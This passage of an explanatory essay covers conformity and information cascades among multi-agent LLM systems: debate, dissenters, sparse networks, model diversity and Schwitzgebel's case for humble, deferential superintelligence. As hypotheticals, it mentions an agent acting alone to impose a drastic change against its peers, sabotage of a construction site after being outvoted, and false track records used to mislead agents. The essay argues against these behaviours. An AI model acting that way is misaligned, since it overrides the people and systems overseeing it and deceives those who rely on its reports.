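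After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had initially divided them, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. But these agents were copies of small models with the same information. Discussion should help more when each member knows something different, as in the decision between Alice and Bob.

A group of agents can have both independent answers and discussion if it records each agent's private answer before the discussion starts. If three agents reach a unanimous verdict, readers can check whether all three agreed from the start or were split two to one.

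### Sharing evidence instead of verdicts

According to the theory of cascades, the most reliable remedy is for agents to share the evidence itself, but in practice they also need to distinguish good evidence from a persuasive argument.

The reasons agents give each other can spread errors as well as correct them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) identified 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after reflecting alone and after seeing only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the full reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo found that adding a one-line reason to a wrong answer raised conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 24.9%.

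The most useful evidence is something the reader can check, such as a calculation or a load test log. But checking takes time, and the reader may decide to trust the sender instead.

Agents that can't share their evidence could share reliable records of their past accuracy instead. All three models that Batra and colleagues tested gave more weight to a peer's stated track record than to whether the peer was a professor or a member of the public. That is sensible if someone has verified the record, but a false record could be an effective way to mislead them.

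### Genuine and assigned dissenters

A dissenter can help by giving the others a reason to reconsider. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one correct dissenter in an otherwise wrong group reduced conformity by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and 16 points on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. *LLMs Trust Their Own* found no such benefit from one correct peer among seven, so the effect may depend on group size or the task.

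Having a "devil's advocate" give a second wrong answer had no clear benefit. It even made 14 of the 23 models slightly more likely to abandon a right answer on MMLU. The dissenter's answer seems to have mattered more than the fact that someone disagreed.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that, in real debates, agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. But the questions that only one agent got right may also have been harder, so the lack of agreement is not necessarily the cause.

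An agent told always to oppose the majority will do so even when the majority is right, and the group may start ignoring it. It would probably be better to tell the agent to search for evidence. For example, one agent reviewing a bridge design could look for ways the design might fail, and report honestly if it found none.

### Fewer connections

Sharing all the evidence can also mislead a group if its beliefs determine what it investigates next. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 with a model of scientists choosing between two methods. They know how well the old method works but are unsure about the new one, which is slightly better. Each scientist tests whichever method currently looks better, shares the results with colleagues and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

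Suppose an old repair for steel plates works 50% of the time and a new one 55%. The new repair has about a 10% chance of succeeding three times or fewer in ten trials. If everyone sees these unlucky results straight away, they may all go back to the old repair, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

In Zollman's model of scientists choosing between methods, sparsely connected groups settled on the better method more often than fully connected ones, but took longer. When scientists see only a few colleagues' results, some are likely to keep testing a new method for longer. The modeled scientists make no calculation errors and have no desire to fit in, so greater reasoning ability would not by itself stop groups from settling on the worse method.

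Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found that this benefit appears mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the two methods are almost equally good and each scientist collects little data. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, described earlier, sparse groups of AI agents took longer to agree than denser ones and were no more accurate. But those agents judged a fixed set of claims and did not choose what evidence to collect.

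Sparse communication also delays useful information. If one reviewer discovers that a bridge is about to collapse, everyone should hear about it immediately. A group could limit communication only for research that can wait, or let everyone communicate freely but assign some members to keep testing the less popular option.

### Differently trained members

Agents with different training are less likely to have all the same blind spots, though even models from different companies make many of the same errors. Shehata and Li found that simulated reviewers from a model's own family reduced its accuracy more than a mixed group did. This is consistent with *LLMs Trust Their Own*, which reports that models favour similar models.

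A different model can also check the first one's reasoning. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tried this with four kinds of bias and got the best results by matching the checking model to the bias. To use this method, an agent would need to know which bias to look for, and developers would have to test each pair of models.

Variety has a drawback if it means adding less accurate members. It may also help little if agents dismiss an unfamiliar colleague who is right. Removing model names from messages could help, but agents would then lose a legitimate clue about which colleagues are likely to make the same errors.

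### Why an agent should still defer sometimes

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that even an AI far more capable than people should be willing to defer. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he proposes designing such systems to be humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble system would recognise a significant chance that those who disagree with it are right. A cautious one would try small steps before large ones, and a multilateral one would seek others' support before acting.

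Part of his reason is that many agents may each be able to act alone. Suppose 99 agents think a drastic change would be harmful and one thinks it would be good. If a single agent can make the change, the dissenter can impose it on everyone. If each agent followed the rule of doing whatever it judged best, the most mistaken agent would then decide the outcome for all of them.

An agent can defer to others in what it does while still judging independently and reporting what it believes. For example, a bridge reviewer could remain convinced that a plate is faulty and say so clearly, but not sabotage the construction site when the others disagree.

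Seeking others' approval protects against error only if they are willing to refuse. A superintelligent AI that consulted seven copies of itself might get seven approvals that all rest on the same mistake. Schwitzgebel suggests consulting both people and AI systems with different designs or goals. Those consulted would need to form their own views before hearing which answer the first system preferred, or its request for approval could start a cascade.
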